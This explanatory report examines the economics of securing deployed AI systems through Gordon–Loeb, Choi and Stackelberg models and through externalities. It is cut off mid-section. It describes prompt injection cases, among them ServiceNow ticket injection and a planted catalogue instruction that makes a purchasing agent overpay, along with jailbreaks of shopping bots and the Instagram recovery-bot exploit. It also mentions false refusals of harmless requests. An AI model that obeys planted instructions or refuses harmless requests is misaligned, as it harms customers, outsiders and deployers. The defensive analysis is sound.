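# Economic incentives for investing in the security of deployed AI systems

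## What it means to secure a deployed AI system, and who pays

A deployed AI system is an AI model in real use, together with the software, data and accounts around it. Shops and banks use such systems to answer customers, and software firms use them to write code. Securing a deployed system means protecting it from attackers who try to rob, misuse or copy it. Protection costs money, takes time and makes the product less convenient, so every company that builds or uses AI has to decide how much protection is worth having. Economists have studied that decision for ordinary computer systems for more than twenty years, in a field called information security economics, and *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that the incentives around AI can have a similar structure.

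Two kinds of company make most of the decisions: the developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses it in a product or business. One firm can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, but a deployer can also rent a developer's model over the internet and write its own software around it.

Suppose an online retailer rents a model and puts it behind the help button on its website. When a customer complains about a late parcel, the system looks up the customer's name, address and past orders, and can then refund up to $100 or send an email. An AI system that takes actions like these, rather than only answering, is an AI agent. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains how this works. Ordinary software sends the model the customer's message and a list of tools, such as one for looking up an order. When the model's text has the form of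 a request for a tool, the software runs the tool and passes the result back to the model without notifying the user. Anyone who can influence the model's text can therefore influence what happens to refunds and records.

### What an attacker can go after

The most direct target is the model's behaviour. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material an AI system reads, to make the system follow the attacker's instructions. At the retailer, an incoming email could contain text asking for another customer's details. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive the retailer's instructions and the email as one stream of text, and the markers between them do not reliably keep the two apart. Rescorla reports that nobody knows a robust defence, and that there may not be one for current kinds of model. The usual advice is to assume that the model will sometimes go wrong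 and to limit the damage.

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the agent can access. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes three features that are dangerous in combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with the outside world. The retailer's agent has all three. Removing any one would block the theft of records by email but also make the agent less useful.

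A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is normally the attacker in a jailbreak, but often the victim in a prompt injection. Journalists tend to confuse the two terms. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* uses "prompt injection" for what people did to Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, in late 2025 and early 2026, which was mostly jailbreaking. Researchers and ordinary users got past its shopping instructions, and some users claimed to have used the underlying paid language model without restriction. Similar stories about McDonald's and Chipotle went viral, but a source familiar with McDonald's told the magazine that an internal investigation had found no evidence, and Chipotle said that its bot does not use generative AI.

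The model is also worth stealing. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and whoever copies them has the model without paying for the training, which Rescorla puts at tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Stealing the weights takes an ordinary break-in at the developer or the company that hosts the model, but a rival can copy much of the model's ability without a break-in through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training its own model on the outputs. Rescorla cites more than 3 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. He also notes that OpenAI alone reportedly served over 2 billion queries a day in 2025, so a developer has little hope of picking every distillation query out of normal traffic. Some developers publish their weights, so nobody needs to steal them, but anyone who runs one of these open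 models can also leave out the developer's filters.

Access controls protect the databases, programs and logins around the model. They are rules and checks that limit who, or which program, can reach a system and what it may do there. A real case at Instagram, which Meta owns, resembles the retailer's. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reported that outsiders had exploited an AI-assisted tool for people locked out of their accounts. The system did not check that the email address a person gave belonged to the account, so it sent password reset links to strangers. Meta blamed a bug in separate code and wrote that the tool itself had worked properly, a version in which it has a legal interest. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video, released by the attackers, in which the bot went along with their request. It also quoted a threat researcher,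 Ian Goldin, who compared such bots to human support staff whom a fraudster can win over. Whether or not the tool worked properly, the remedy is a check in ordinary code that no conversation with the model can override.

A security failure requires an attacker. When an AI system goes wrong without one, the problem is conventionally called a safety failure, although Rescorla adds that the line can blur. CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI, describes an incident of each kind. Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 because its chatbot, which no one had attacked, misstated the airline's bereavement policy. A car dealership's chatbot agreed to sell a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe for $1 after a customer manipulated it. Safety cases like the airline's are still useful evidence about who pays. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports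 that courts, regulators and insurers are leaving businesses to pay for answers their chatbots invent. A court might be more lenient with a company that a criminal had tricked, but the safety cases don't show whether it would be.

### Who can prevent the loss, and who bears it

Three more parties have something at stake when the retailer's agent leaks data. Customers have their records in the system. Outsiders get hurt even though they have no dealings with the retailer or the developer, such as a person whose address is on file because a friend once sent them a gift. An insurer may have agreed, for a premium, to cover part of the retailer's loss.

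CoSAI describes a nearly identical case, in which a prompt injection gets past a customer chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a database. The model developer is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The cloud platform is responsible for keeping its clients' systems apart. Whoever wrote the application should have built the checks that keep a chatbot away from such data, and the company that deployed it should have decided which data the chatbot could reach and prepared for an incident. The retailer wrote its own application, so it has both of these last two roles. If it ran an open model on its own servers, it would also take on most of the other responsibilities. CoSAI expects that without a division of this kind, each firm will blame another.

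The division of responsibility for securing deployed AI systems is far from settled. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) describes the same confusion in the early days of cloud computing, which ended with provider and customer each taking a share. One of the 272 experts polled for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a consensus that developers are primarily responsible for security weaknesses, but rejected it, arguing that no system can be expected to secure itself.

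The disagreement has practical effects. According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, Aaron Costello of the security firm AppOmni showed that instructions in a support ticket could lead AI agents on ServiceNow, a business software platform, to email out data from someone else's ticket. ServiceNow replied that the system was working as designed. It warned customers but left the feature on by default, which in effect made them responsible for prevention. Costello's firm sells protection against such problems, but he conceded ServiceNow's main point, that putting a person in the loop would fix the problem but undercut the automation customers were paying for.

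For the retailer, prevention and loss fall out as follows.

| Attack | Who can prevent it | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection that sends out customer records | Developer, by training the model to resist; retailer, by limiting what the agent can reach | Customers and outsiders in the records; retailer, through repairs, claims and lost trade; insurer, if the policy covers it |
| Jailbreak of the help agent | Developer, by training and filters; retailer, by its own filters and limits on use | Retailer, in computing bills and embarrassment; outsiders, if someone acts on harmful output |
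| Theft of the model's weights | Developer, or the company hosting the model | Developer, in lost sales; outsiders, if the thief removes the safeguards |
| Distillation | Developer, by watching for unusual patterns of queries | Developer, as a rival catches up |
| Break-in through ordinary software or logins | Retailer; customers, in part, by using two-factor login | Customers; retailer; insurer, if the policy covers it |

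The developer has good reason to guard its own weights, since it would bear most of the loss if they were stolen. It can also reduce the risk of prompt injection, but it has less incentive to do so because it loses little directly when a retailer's records leak. The people in those records lose a good deal and can do almost nothing to prevent it. Customers can sometimes protect themselves. When intruders abused an AI tool to hack Instagram accounts, Meta wrote that they could log in only where the account holder had not turned on two-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity. Even so, SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* puts the number of people potentially affected at 20,225, an upper bound because some of them may have reset their own passwords.

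*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic analysis of accident law to this arrangement. Liability should fall on the party that can reduce the harm most cheaply, and where several parties can each reduce it, any party with nothing to lose will tend to invest too little. Contracts divide the loss between developer and deployer, but the person harmed is not a party to them. A cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and so is missing from the firm's accounts, is an externality, one of the standard explanations for low spending on security. The gift recipient's loss is an example. A customer's loss is nearly one, because shoppers cannot see how well a retailer protects its agent and so cannot switch to a more careful retailer.

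### What counts as spending on security

The retailer can pay for security in at least seven ways. It can hire staff, buy tools such as monitoring software, and commission testing, in which specialists attack the agent to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Testing has to continue after launch. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) points out that new capabilities bring new ways to attack, and that further training can weaken a model's existing protections.

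A "security budget" normally covers those three. According to IANS Research, which surveys corporate security chiefs, the average budget goes mainly to staff (39%), software (29%) and outsourcing (12%) (*What are the Top Security Budget Spend Priorities?*, 2025). The other four appear elsewhere in the accounts or not at all.

Extra computing is one cost of securing a deployed AI system. A second model that screens every message makes the product more expensive to run, and finance will probably record the expense as a running cost. Another cost comes from false refusals, when a safeguard blocks a harmless request by mistake. A customer who asks how to return a leaking battery and is refused may phone the call centre or shop somewhere else, and the company's accounts don't link the lost sale to the safeguard.

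Narrowing an AI agent's permissions leaves more work for people. If the agent may not issue refunds, people must issue them, and if it needs approval first, people must review its requests. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through approvals without reading them, in which case the approvals slow work down and provide little protection. Deciding how much to permit becomes harder as agents become more capable. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which a company whose controls lag behind can do better by deploying a more capable AI system less widely, because the system can raise the company's security burden faster than its productivity.

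Delay is the last of the seven. Each extra week of testing is a week without the savings the agent was supposed to bring. Withdrawing a product has the same effect, and Meta switched off its support tool the day it discovered the attacks. A security blog that Krebs quoted had described the tool as an answer to Instagram's poor human support, which could take weeks to recover an account, so the shutdown presumably also hurt users who were locked out.

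A budget figure can therefore understate or overstate how well an AI system is protected. A retailer that never connects its agent to customer records gains a lot of protection without any spending that would show up in a survey. Another could have a large security department that nobody consulted about the agent. *Cybersecurity Budget 2027* (Treadwell, 2026) reports an IANS finding that 38% of organisations fund AI security outside the security budget.

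Security of AI means protecting AI systems from attack, while AI for security means using AI tools to defend other computers, for instance by sorting through alerts. The US standards agency NIST separates the two in its draft Cyber AI Profile, and treats defence against attackers who use AI as a third area. Reports on budgets don't always make this distinction. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline* reports that 69% of the security chiefs in the IANS survey for 2026 named AI as a priority for new money. Treadwell describes the same 69% as "AI for security". The figure could therefore include a retailer that bought an AI alarm system but left its help agent unprotected.

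### Three ways to set the budget

The simplest method is to set the security budget as a fixed ratio of the company's IT spending or revenue, often after checking what its peers do. One benchmark in Help Net Security's *CISOs grapple with AI demands within flat budgets* (2026) puts security at 0.75% of revenue. Ratios are easy to defend, but they have little to do with risk. If the retailer lets its agent issue refunds, a thief has more to gain, but the IT budget barely changes, so a security budget tied to it barely changes either. Treadwell notes that IT spending is growing faster than security spending, so the ratio can also fall while protection improves.

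A more principled method starts from expected loss, the probability of a breach multiplied by the loss it would cause. Suppose the retailer estimates a 2% chance each year of a breach that would cost $5 million. Its expected loss is 0.02 × $5 million, or $100,000 a year. A filter that halves the probability is worth $50,000 a year to the retailer, so it should buy the filter at $30,000 a year but not at $80,000. The Gordon–Loeb rule, from a well-known economic model, caps such spending at a fraction of expected loss. In practice, nobody knows the real probability of a breach, especially for a kind of system that has existed for only a few years. The retailer will also leave out any part of the $5 million that falls on other people.

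The third method is to wait for an incident. After the Instagram attacks, Meta promised to fix the missing check before relaunching the tool and began reviewing similar account recovery processes across its platforms. Meta did not disclose in its letter what it had spent on such checks beforehand, but the wider review came after the damage. Waiting has some logic, because an attack shows exactly where the hole is. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* treats waiting as a real option, since a defender can fund either discovery, to prevent a compromise, or repair, to shorten one. However, a system that will eventually be safe from each known attack can still be at serious risk today.

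Most companies probably mix the three. Infosecurity Magazine reports that IANS found security budget growth depends most on who owns a company and how well it is doing financially, which looks more like budgeting by ratio than by calculating risk.

### Does low spending cause exposure?

It is hard to test whether companies leave their AI systems open to attack because they spend too little on protecting them. IANS (2026) asked 113 security chiefs to rate their present AI risk from 1 to 10. Those with mature AI security programmes averaged 3.7, and those with the least mature averaged 7.8. These ratings measure perceived risk, which may have little to do with how often attackers get in.

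Counts of real attacks would help, but they are hard to interpret. Companies often raise security spending after a breach, so breaches and large budgets can appear together. Big companies spend more and also attract more attackers, and companies that look harder for intrusions find more of them. Prompt injection also has no complete remedy, so some exposure would remain even with a generous budget.

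Economic models can show when a profit-seeking company would choose weak protection, and experiments can measure how much protection a defence provides and how much it worsens the product. Surveys record what companies budget, and breach records and scans show where attackers get in, but it is hard to isolate causes from either source. Markets, courts and insurers provide evidence of how much of a loss falls on the company that could have prevented it. Individual company decisions show what managers gave up when security and revenue conflicted.

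## Models of one company choosing its security budget

The retailer can use expected loss to decide whether a particular filter is worth its price, but not when to stop buying protection. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) works out how much a company should spend on protecting a set of information if it cares only about its own expected profit. Economists have since extended and disputed the model, and in 2026 some adapted it to AI systems.

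### The Gordon–Loeb model

In the model, a company holds something worth attacking, such as the retailer's customer records. The probability of an attack during a single period is t. Given the defences already in place, an attack succeeds with probability v, the vulnerability, and a successful attack costs the company C dollars. Gordon and Loeb assume that a company can do little about whether criminals target it, so they hold t fixed and include it in the loss, L = tC. If a breach would cost $20 million and the chance of an attack is 50%, L is $10 million. The company's expected loss is vL if it does nothing more.

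The company can spend z dollars on extra protection. The breach function, S(z, v), gives the probability that an attack succeeds after that spending. Gordon and Loeb assume that a system nobody can breach stays that way whatever the company spends, and that spending nothing leaves the vulnerability at v. Each extra dollar lowers the probability of a breach by less than the dollar before it. Enough money can bring the probability close to zero but never to zero.

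The company picks z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

A company should increase its security spending until the last dollar lowers expected loss by exactly one dollar. In symbols, −S_z(z*, v) × L = 1, where z* is the best amount to spend, v is the company's vulnerability before that spending, L is the loss from a breach, and S_z is the rate at which the breach probability changes with spending.

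One example of a breach function is S = v/(kz + 1), in which k measures how much protection a dollar buys. If v = 0.5, L = $10 million and k = 1 per $1 million, the company starts with an expected loss of $5 million. The first million it spends cuts the breach probability from 0.50 to 0.25, which lowers the expected loss by $2.5 million. A second million would cut the probability only to 0.17 and lower the expected loss by about $0.83 million, less than it costs. At the best budget, one more dollar of spending lowers the expected loss by one dollar. This means kvL/(kz + 1)² = 1, so kz + 1 = √5 and z is about $1.24 million.

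The company spends a quarter of its expected loss on security, and an attack still succeeds 22% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would take $9 million in total, nearly twice the company's expected loss without any security spending.

With this breach function, the best budget never exceeds 25% of expected loss, whatever the values of v, L and k. Other functions allow somewhat more. Gordon and Loeb studied the family v/(az + 1)^b, where a corresponds to k and a larger b makes spending more effective. The ceiling for this family is (b/(b + 1))^(b+1), which is 25% at b = 1, about 30% at b = 2, and approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as b grows. They found the same 1/e ceiling for an exponential function, v^(az+1), and noted that the best budget is usually well below the ceiling.

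Gordon and Loeb also conclude from the exponential function that a company may do better to protect moderately vulnerable information than the most vulnerable information. If L is still $10 million and a = 1 per $1 million, a company with a vulnerability of 0.5 should spend about $1.79 million. A company with a vulnerability of 0.9 should spend nothing, although its expected loss is $9 million, because the first $1 million would cut the breach probability only from 0.90 to 0.81 and save $0.9 million.

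That result is troubling for prompt injection, which has no known robust defence. If filters barely reduce the probability that an injected instruction works, a company that considers only its own costs may buy none and leave its most exposed system as it is. It could also remove the system's access to anything valuable, but in Gordon and Loeb's model the company chooses only how much to spend.

### When the 37% ceiling fails

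Gordon and Loeb left open whether any ceiling applied to every breach function that met their conditions, but conjectured that if one did, it would be 1/e. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Willemson disproved the conjecture with an example in which the right budget reaches 50%. Slightly loosening the original conditions raises the figure further.

The ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before. If S* is the breach probability at the best budget z*, then the last dollar spent removes a fraction 1/(L × S*) of the remaining risk, and every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Adding these up gives z*/(L × S*) ≤ ln(v/S*), or z* ≤ L × S* × ln(v/S*). The right-hand side is largest when S* = v/e, where it equals the ceiling, vL/e. Both of Gordon and Loeb's families meet this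 condition.

Real defences may not have diminishing returns. If an attacker tries all ten doors, locking nine does little, and most of the benefit comes from locking the last. In such cases, the best budget can be zero for a system with low vulnerability, then jump to a large sum once vulnerability passes some threshold. Suppose the retailer could spend $4 million rebuilding its help agent so that ordinary code checks every request for a customer's records, and that this would remove nearly all of a $5 million expected loss. The rebuild would be worth buying even at 80% of the expected loss, though half a rebuild might be worth nothing.

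In *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson also points out that Gordon and Loeb's original conditions don't require the breach probability after spending to rise with the vulnerability before it. A function could meet all of the conditions and still imply that, of two companies spending the same amount, the one that started out more vulnerable ends up safer. He proposes ruling such functions out.

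Practitioners can misread the ceiling even where it holds, because Gordon and Loeb's z covers only spending on top of existing defences, whose effect is already in v. A retailer whose total security budget is 60% of the loss it still expects has not necessarily overspent, since the existing budget may be the reason the remaining loss is small. The line between old and new spending is also somewhat arbitrary. The company in the worked example ends with a vulnerability of 0.22. If it used that figure as its new v and repeated the calculation, the result would be another $0.5 million of spending, because in the formula the first new dollar is always highly productive.

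If t is fixed, criminals try equally hard whether the company has good defences or none. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) instead models an attacker who also invests. The defender's best spending is then generally substantially higher than Gordon and Loeb's model predicts, and it can shift abruptly as vulnerability changes.

*A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks that come in bursts, as they often do after somebody discovers a new flaw. Each attack temporarily raises the chance of another. The company can adjust its spending continuously over a year, and its protection loses value at 20% a year if it does not keep paying. In the main example, about 60 attacks arrive in a year, each succeeds with probability 0.65 if the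 company adds no protection, and each success costs $10,000 on average. The best policy cuts expected losses from about $395,000 to about $142,000.

Under that policy, spending rises after an attack and falls as the danger passes. This gives some support to companies that wait for an incident before they spend, although the policy raises spending after any attempted attack, successful or not. The gain over the best constant rate of spending was 15% for a company that began with almost no protection and 2.6% for one that was already well protected.

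Most of the benefit, however, came from knowing how many attacks to expect. For a company starting with no added protection, the adaptive policy was worth 7.6% to 11.4% more than a plan based on 27 attacks a year, the rate in quiet periods. It was worth at most 0.6% more than a plan that used the correct yearly average but ignored the bursts. A company with a roughly correct estimate of its average attack rate can therefore safely ignore the bursts, at least while it cares only about average losses, but a company deploying a new kind of AI system is unlikely to have such an estimate.

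### Budgets for watching AI agents

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* applies the Gordon–Loeb ceiling to AI agents. Its example is a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. A supplier's catalogue page contains a planted instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review. If every order were at the 50,000-rupee limit, the overpayment would total roughly 330,000 rupees.

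The book proposes adding up the expected harm from all of an agent's actions and spending at most about a third of that total on controls, which include human reviewers, automatic cut-offs and records of what the agent did. It treats any further spending as over-insurance. The rule is a reasonable rough check on overspending but too strict as a limit, because it depends on the same conditions on the breach function, and an automatic cut-off might well have the all-or-nothing returns for which the limit fails. The forty orders are a better guide to where the money should go. A human clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, while the agent repeats the mistake until somebody looks, so a daily review could stop most of the loss even if it didn't prevent the first bad order.

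The same chapter has a small model of how many actions people should review. Let c be the cost of reviewing one action, h the harm to expect from an action nobody reviews, and a the share of actions that go unreviewed. The cost per action is

c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

where β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. With β = 1.5, suppose a review costs $1. If the expected harm is 30 cents, the company does best to review about 22% of actions. At 80 cents it should review about 92%, and at anything above $1 it should review everything. The numbers are illustrations. The authors say plainly that nobody has estimated these parameters, and they ask for a measurement from a real deployment.

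### Choosing AI and security together

The retailer can respond to a dangerous agent in a way that Gordon and Loeb's company cannot, by using the agent less. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (April 2026), Sukwoong Choi of the University at Albany has the company choose two things at once: how widely to deploy AI, written α, and how much to spend on securing it, written d. Its profit is

(θ + μ)α − α²/2 − [α/(α + d)] × λαθ − d

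Capability, θ, is how much a unit of AI can do. Readiness, μ, is how well the company has organised its work to benefit from AI. The loss factor, λ, is how much damage a successful attack can do, which depends on how well the company keeps its systems apart. The first two terms are the value of AI minus the growing difficulty of spreading it through the business. The next term is the probability of a breach, α/(α + d), multiplied by the damage, λαθ. Wider deployment therefore increases the expected damage both by giving attackers more ways in and by giving them more to reach. All quantities are index numbers, not dollars.

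Sometimes the company should spend nothing on AI security. The first unit of spending reduces expected loss by λθ and costs 1. If λθ is at most 1, the first unit saves no more than it costs, and later units save even less. Choi's formula then gives a breach probability of 1, which he interprets as leaving the extra exposure created by AI undefended while the company's ordinary security continues, not as a certain breach. A company that spends nothing on AI security may therefore be reckless, or its agent may have nothing to steal. For the retailer, λθ might be below 1 if the agent could only read out opening hours and delivery prices.

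When λθ is above 1, the best security spending is α(√(λθ) − 1) and the best deployment is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ). The table shows the results for μ = 3 and λ = 2.

| | Capability θ = 1 | Capability θ = 2 | Capability θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment if nobody attacked | 4.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| Deployment chosen | 2.17 | 2.00 | 2.34 |
| Security spending | 0.90 | 2.00 | 4.28 |
| Breach probability | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
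| Expected loss from breaches | 3.07 | 4.00 | 6.63 |
| Profit | 2.36 | 2.00 | 2.75 |

When capability doubles from 1 to 2, the company uses less AI, spends more than twice as much on security and makes less profit. Choi calls this the deployment paradox. Better AI makes each unit of deployment more valuable, but it also raises the combined cost of breaches and defence, and that cost rises faster as long as θ is below λ. Above that point, the gain in productivity outweighs the added cost. Profit recovers slowly, so a company using AI of capability 1 should refuse a free upgrade unless the new system's capability is above about 3.34. If λ is 1 or less, the paradox never appears.

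Between the first and last columns of the table, the probability of a breach halves, but the expected loss more than doubles. The company's security therefore improves when judged by the number of breaches and worsens when judged by losses, although the company makes the right decision for its own profits in every column.

The unusual results here depend on Choi's assumption that more capable AI comes with wider access. He argues that companies get value from better systems by connecting them to more data and letting them make more decisions, and that the companies' controls have not kept up. This describes some companies well, but the retailer could switch to a stronger model and keep the same $100 refund limit and order database. If access does not grow with capability, the deployment figures become 2.17, 3.17 and 5.17, and the paradox disappears.

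Choi treats this assumption as a limit on where the model applies, and says that no existing dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems as those systems improve. He also leaves out the possibility that better AI helps with defence, for example by spotting unusual activity, which would work against the paradox. His comparison of industries, in which healthcare sits at the turning point and retail never shows the paradox, is weaker evidence than it may look because of how he sets λ. He scales each industry's average breach cost so that the global average equals 1, which is also the value at which the paradox becomes possible, so the choice of scale determines which industries can have it.

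A company in this position may maximize profit by leaving some known weaknesses unfixed, which Choi calls rational security debt. Lowering λ means separating databases, rewriting permissions and persuading departments to give up access, and each further step costs more than the last. Suppose that lowering λ by an amount I costs cI²/2. With θ = 1 and μ = 3, a company that starts at λ = 2 and faces c = 4 should lower λ to about 1.47. Its profit, after paying for the work, rises from 2.36 to about 2.75, but it is still in the range where better AI reduces deployment.

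The word "debt" fits if the company has weighed the costs. An outsider cannot tell whether it has, because a company that never looked at its permissions would have the same weaknesses.

### Finding flaws first or repairing them fast

In Choi's model, breaches become more likely as deployment grows, but no attacker decides whether the retailer is worth attacking. Majumdar and Chavan's *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (October 2026) centres on that decision. In a Stackelberg model, one side commits first and the other responds. Here the company chooses its defences, and the attacker sees them and decides how hard to search for a way in.

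Before turning to economics, the analysis considers whether testing and repair can ever remove every working attack. Suppose there are N possible attacks on a system. In each round of testing, every attack that still works has a probability of at least ε of being found. The company repairs whatever it finds, and later updates never undo a repair. The chance that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most N(1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure that none is left. With a 1% chance, 1,152 rounds are enough.

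Finding and repairing every attack takes far fewer rounds of testing when each repair covers a whole family of similar attacks. If testers hit one of 1,000 attacks at random each round and repair only that one, they need about 7,500 rounds on average to repair them all. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and testers repair the whole family after each discovery, they need about 29. The retailer therefore has a reason to prefer a repair that stops the agent from sending records to outside addresses over one that blocks a particular wording.

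The set of possible attacks grows as an AI system gains new capabilities. If the attacks form an endless list and the company blocks one per round, in order, then every attack is eventually blocked. But after any number of rounds, some attacks still work, and an attacker needs only one.

The company therefore has to decide how much protection to buy, knowing that it won't be complete. Majumdar and Chavan describe a race between the company and an attacker to find a flaw. The company finds and closes flaws at rate m, and if the attacker gets there first, the company ends the break-in at rate n. Testing raises m, and incident response raises n. Searching costs the attacker money, and a successful break-in earns the attacker money for as long as it lasts.

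Suppose the attacker gains g per unit of time inside the system, finds flaws at rate r per unit of effort and pays a price p per unit of effort. The first small amount of effort then earns gr/(mn) per unit and costs p per unit, so a profit-seeking attacker will not start if m × n is at least B = gr/p. The company can deter the attacker by finding flaws faster or by repairing faster, because a break-in that lasts ten minutes may not be worth the search.

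Deterring attackers completely is not always the company's cheapest option. In the paper's main example, m and n both start at 1, B is 4, and each unit of time with an attacker inside costs the company 8. An extra unit of m costs 1.5 and an extra unit of n costs 2. If the company buys neither, an attack opportunity ends in a break-in half the time and costs 4 on average. Complete deterrence costs about 3.43. The company does better to spend 1.40, mostly on faster repair, and accept a break-in one time in three, because its expected loss is then about 1.63 and its total cost 3.03.

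Deterrence is the best choice in this example only if an extra unit of m costs 1 or less, or an extra unit of n costs 0.25 or less. In general, these thresholds rise with the company's loss and fall with the attacker's gain. A company that would lose little if criminals stole data they value highly therefore has the least reason to pay for deterrence.

The split between testing and repair depends on how cheap attacks are. When Majumdar and Chavan made searching very cheap for the attacker, the best plan put all the extra money into repair. This cut the average time under compromise to 0.30, from 0.79 for a company that could invest only in finding flaws, and the total cost to 4.10, from 6.57. When searching cost the attacker slightly more, both companies suffered break-ins 58% of the time, but the break-ins lasted less than half as long at the company that also invested in repair.

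Majumdar and Chavan acknowledge that they invented these parameters. Their simulations closely matched their formulas, but the simulations drew random numbers from the same assumptions, so the match checks the algebra and is not evidence about actual attackers. The most doubtful assumption is that repairs last. Further training can undo them, and the guarantee about finite sets of attacks then fails.

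### Where the numbers would come from

To use any of these models, a company needs to know how likely an attack is to succeed, what a successful attack would cost and how much protection a dollar buys. The last is probably the hardest to estimate. For the company with a vulnerability of 0.5 and a potential loss of $10 million, the best budget changes with k, the productivity of spending, even if everything else stays the same. If k is 0.2 per $1 million, the best budget is zero and half of all attacks succeed. If k is 1, the best budget is $1.24 million, as calculated earlier. If k is 5, it falls to $0.8 million because good protection takes less spending, and only one attack in ten succeeds.

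So a company with a small budget may have excellent defences or useless ones. Few companies could say which value of k describes their AI systems, because products for filtering prompts are new, attackers adapt to them, and a figure measured on last year's AI model may not hold for this year's. Even the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2024), Gordon and Loeb's own school, recommends their model as a framework for thinking about costs and benefits but warns that there is "no silver bullet" for finding the right amount to spend.

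Errors in estimating the loss matter somewhat less, because the best budget in the example grows roughly with the square root of L. A company that estimated the loss at $10 million when it was really $40 million would spend $1.24 million instead of the best budget of $3.47 million. Its total expected cost would be about $10.2 million, compared with $7.9 million at the best budget and $20 million with no extra spending.

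Gordon and Loeb assume a risk-neutral company, one that is indifferent between a certain $50,000 and an even chance of gaining $200,000 or losing $100,000. They say that this assumption is unrealistic when a loss would be catastrophic, and that they did not intend their model for such cases. The 37% ceiling therefore can't be relied on for cases such as a breach that would bankrupt a small retailer or the theft of an AI model that could help somebody do great harm.

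The models also count only the losses that the company itself bears, except in an extension where Choi adds harm to outsiders. Leaving out that harm makes the best budget smaller.

Within those limits, a company in these models can have accurate numbers, make no mistakes, and still choose to leave itself exposed. In Gordon and Loeb's model it always does, since no finite budget makes a vulnerable system perfectly secure. In Choi's model the company always accepts some probability of a breach, and in Majumdar and Chavan's it does so whenever deterrence costs more than the losses it would prevent. Exposure alone therefore does not prove that a company has underfunded its security. Proof would require showing that the company could have bought a control that would have prevented more loss than it cost.

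## Models of competition, suppliers and harm to outsiders

The security budget that is best for a company can be far too small once losses to other people are counted. In the Gordon–Loeb example, a company with a vulnerability of 0.5 and a potential loss of $10 million did best to spend $1.24 million. If a breach would also cost other people $30 million, because the stolen records are about them, the company's own loss would stay the same, and so would its budget. Minimising the total cost to everyone would mean putting the full $40 million into the formula, which gives a budget of $3.47 million.

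| | Company's choice | Best for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | $1.24 million | $3.47 million |
| Breach probability | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| Company's expected loss | $2.24 million | $1.12 million |
| Outsiders' expected loss | $6.71 million | $3.35 million |
| Total cost, including spending | $10.2 million | $7.9 million |

The larger budget would leave the company $1.12 million worse off and outsiders $3.35 million better off. The outsiders could in theory pay the company to make the change, and both sides would gain, but someone like the gift recipient in the retailer's records doesn't know there is anything to pay for. Giving the company better information wouldn't change its decision, because its figures are already right.

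The gap depends on how much of the loss the company bears. With this breach function, a company that bears a quarter of the total loss accepts twice the breach probability that would be best for everyone. If it bore only $2 million of the $40 million, it would spend nothing on security.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, applies the same reasoning to AI. Companies have less reason to prevent harms that are spread across many people, appear late or are hard to trace to a source, and many harms from AI fall on third parties. The report gives the example of a system that people use to make intimate images of someone without consent, where the price of the product does not reflect the harm to the victim. Leaked records also fit this description, since a person whose identity is stolen a year later can rarely tell which company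 lost the data.

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* argued in 2001 that bad incentives cause insecurity at least as much as bad technology does. His best-known example is cash machine fraud. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud, although they spent less on security.

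This comparison covers a few countries whose banks surely differed in other ways. But if Anderson's explanation is right, it complicates the table above, in which a company that bears less of the loss spends less. The European banks spent more and got less for it. A company that doesn't suffer from failures may also lack a reason to check whether its spending works, so a large budget is weak evidence that the company has the right incentives.

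Anderson also cited the economist Hal Varian's observation that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack others. An AI agent that can send email creates the same problem. The retailer has a strong reason to stop its help agent from giving away refunds, and a weaker one to stop an attacker from using the agent to send fraudulent messages to strangers.

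### Buyers who cannot see security

Customers, unlike outsiders, can reward a careful company by buying from it, but only if they know which company is careful. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), George Akerlof worked out what can happen when they don't, using the example of used cars, where only the seller knows whether a car is a bad one, or "lemon".

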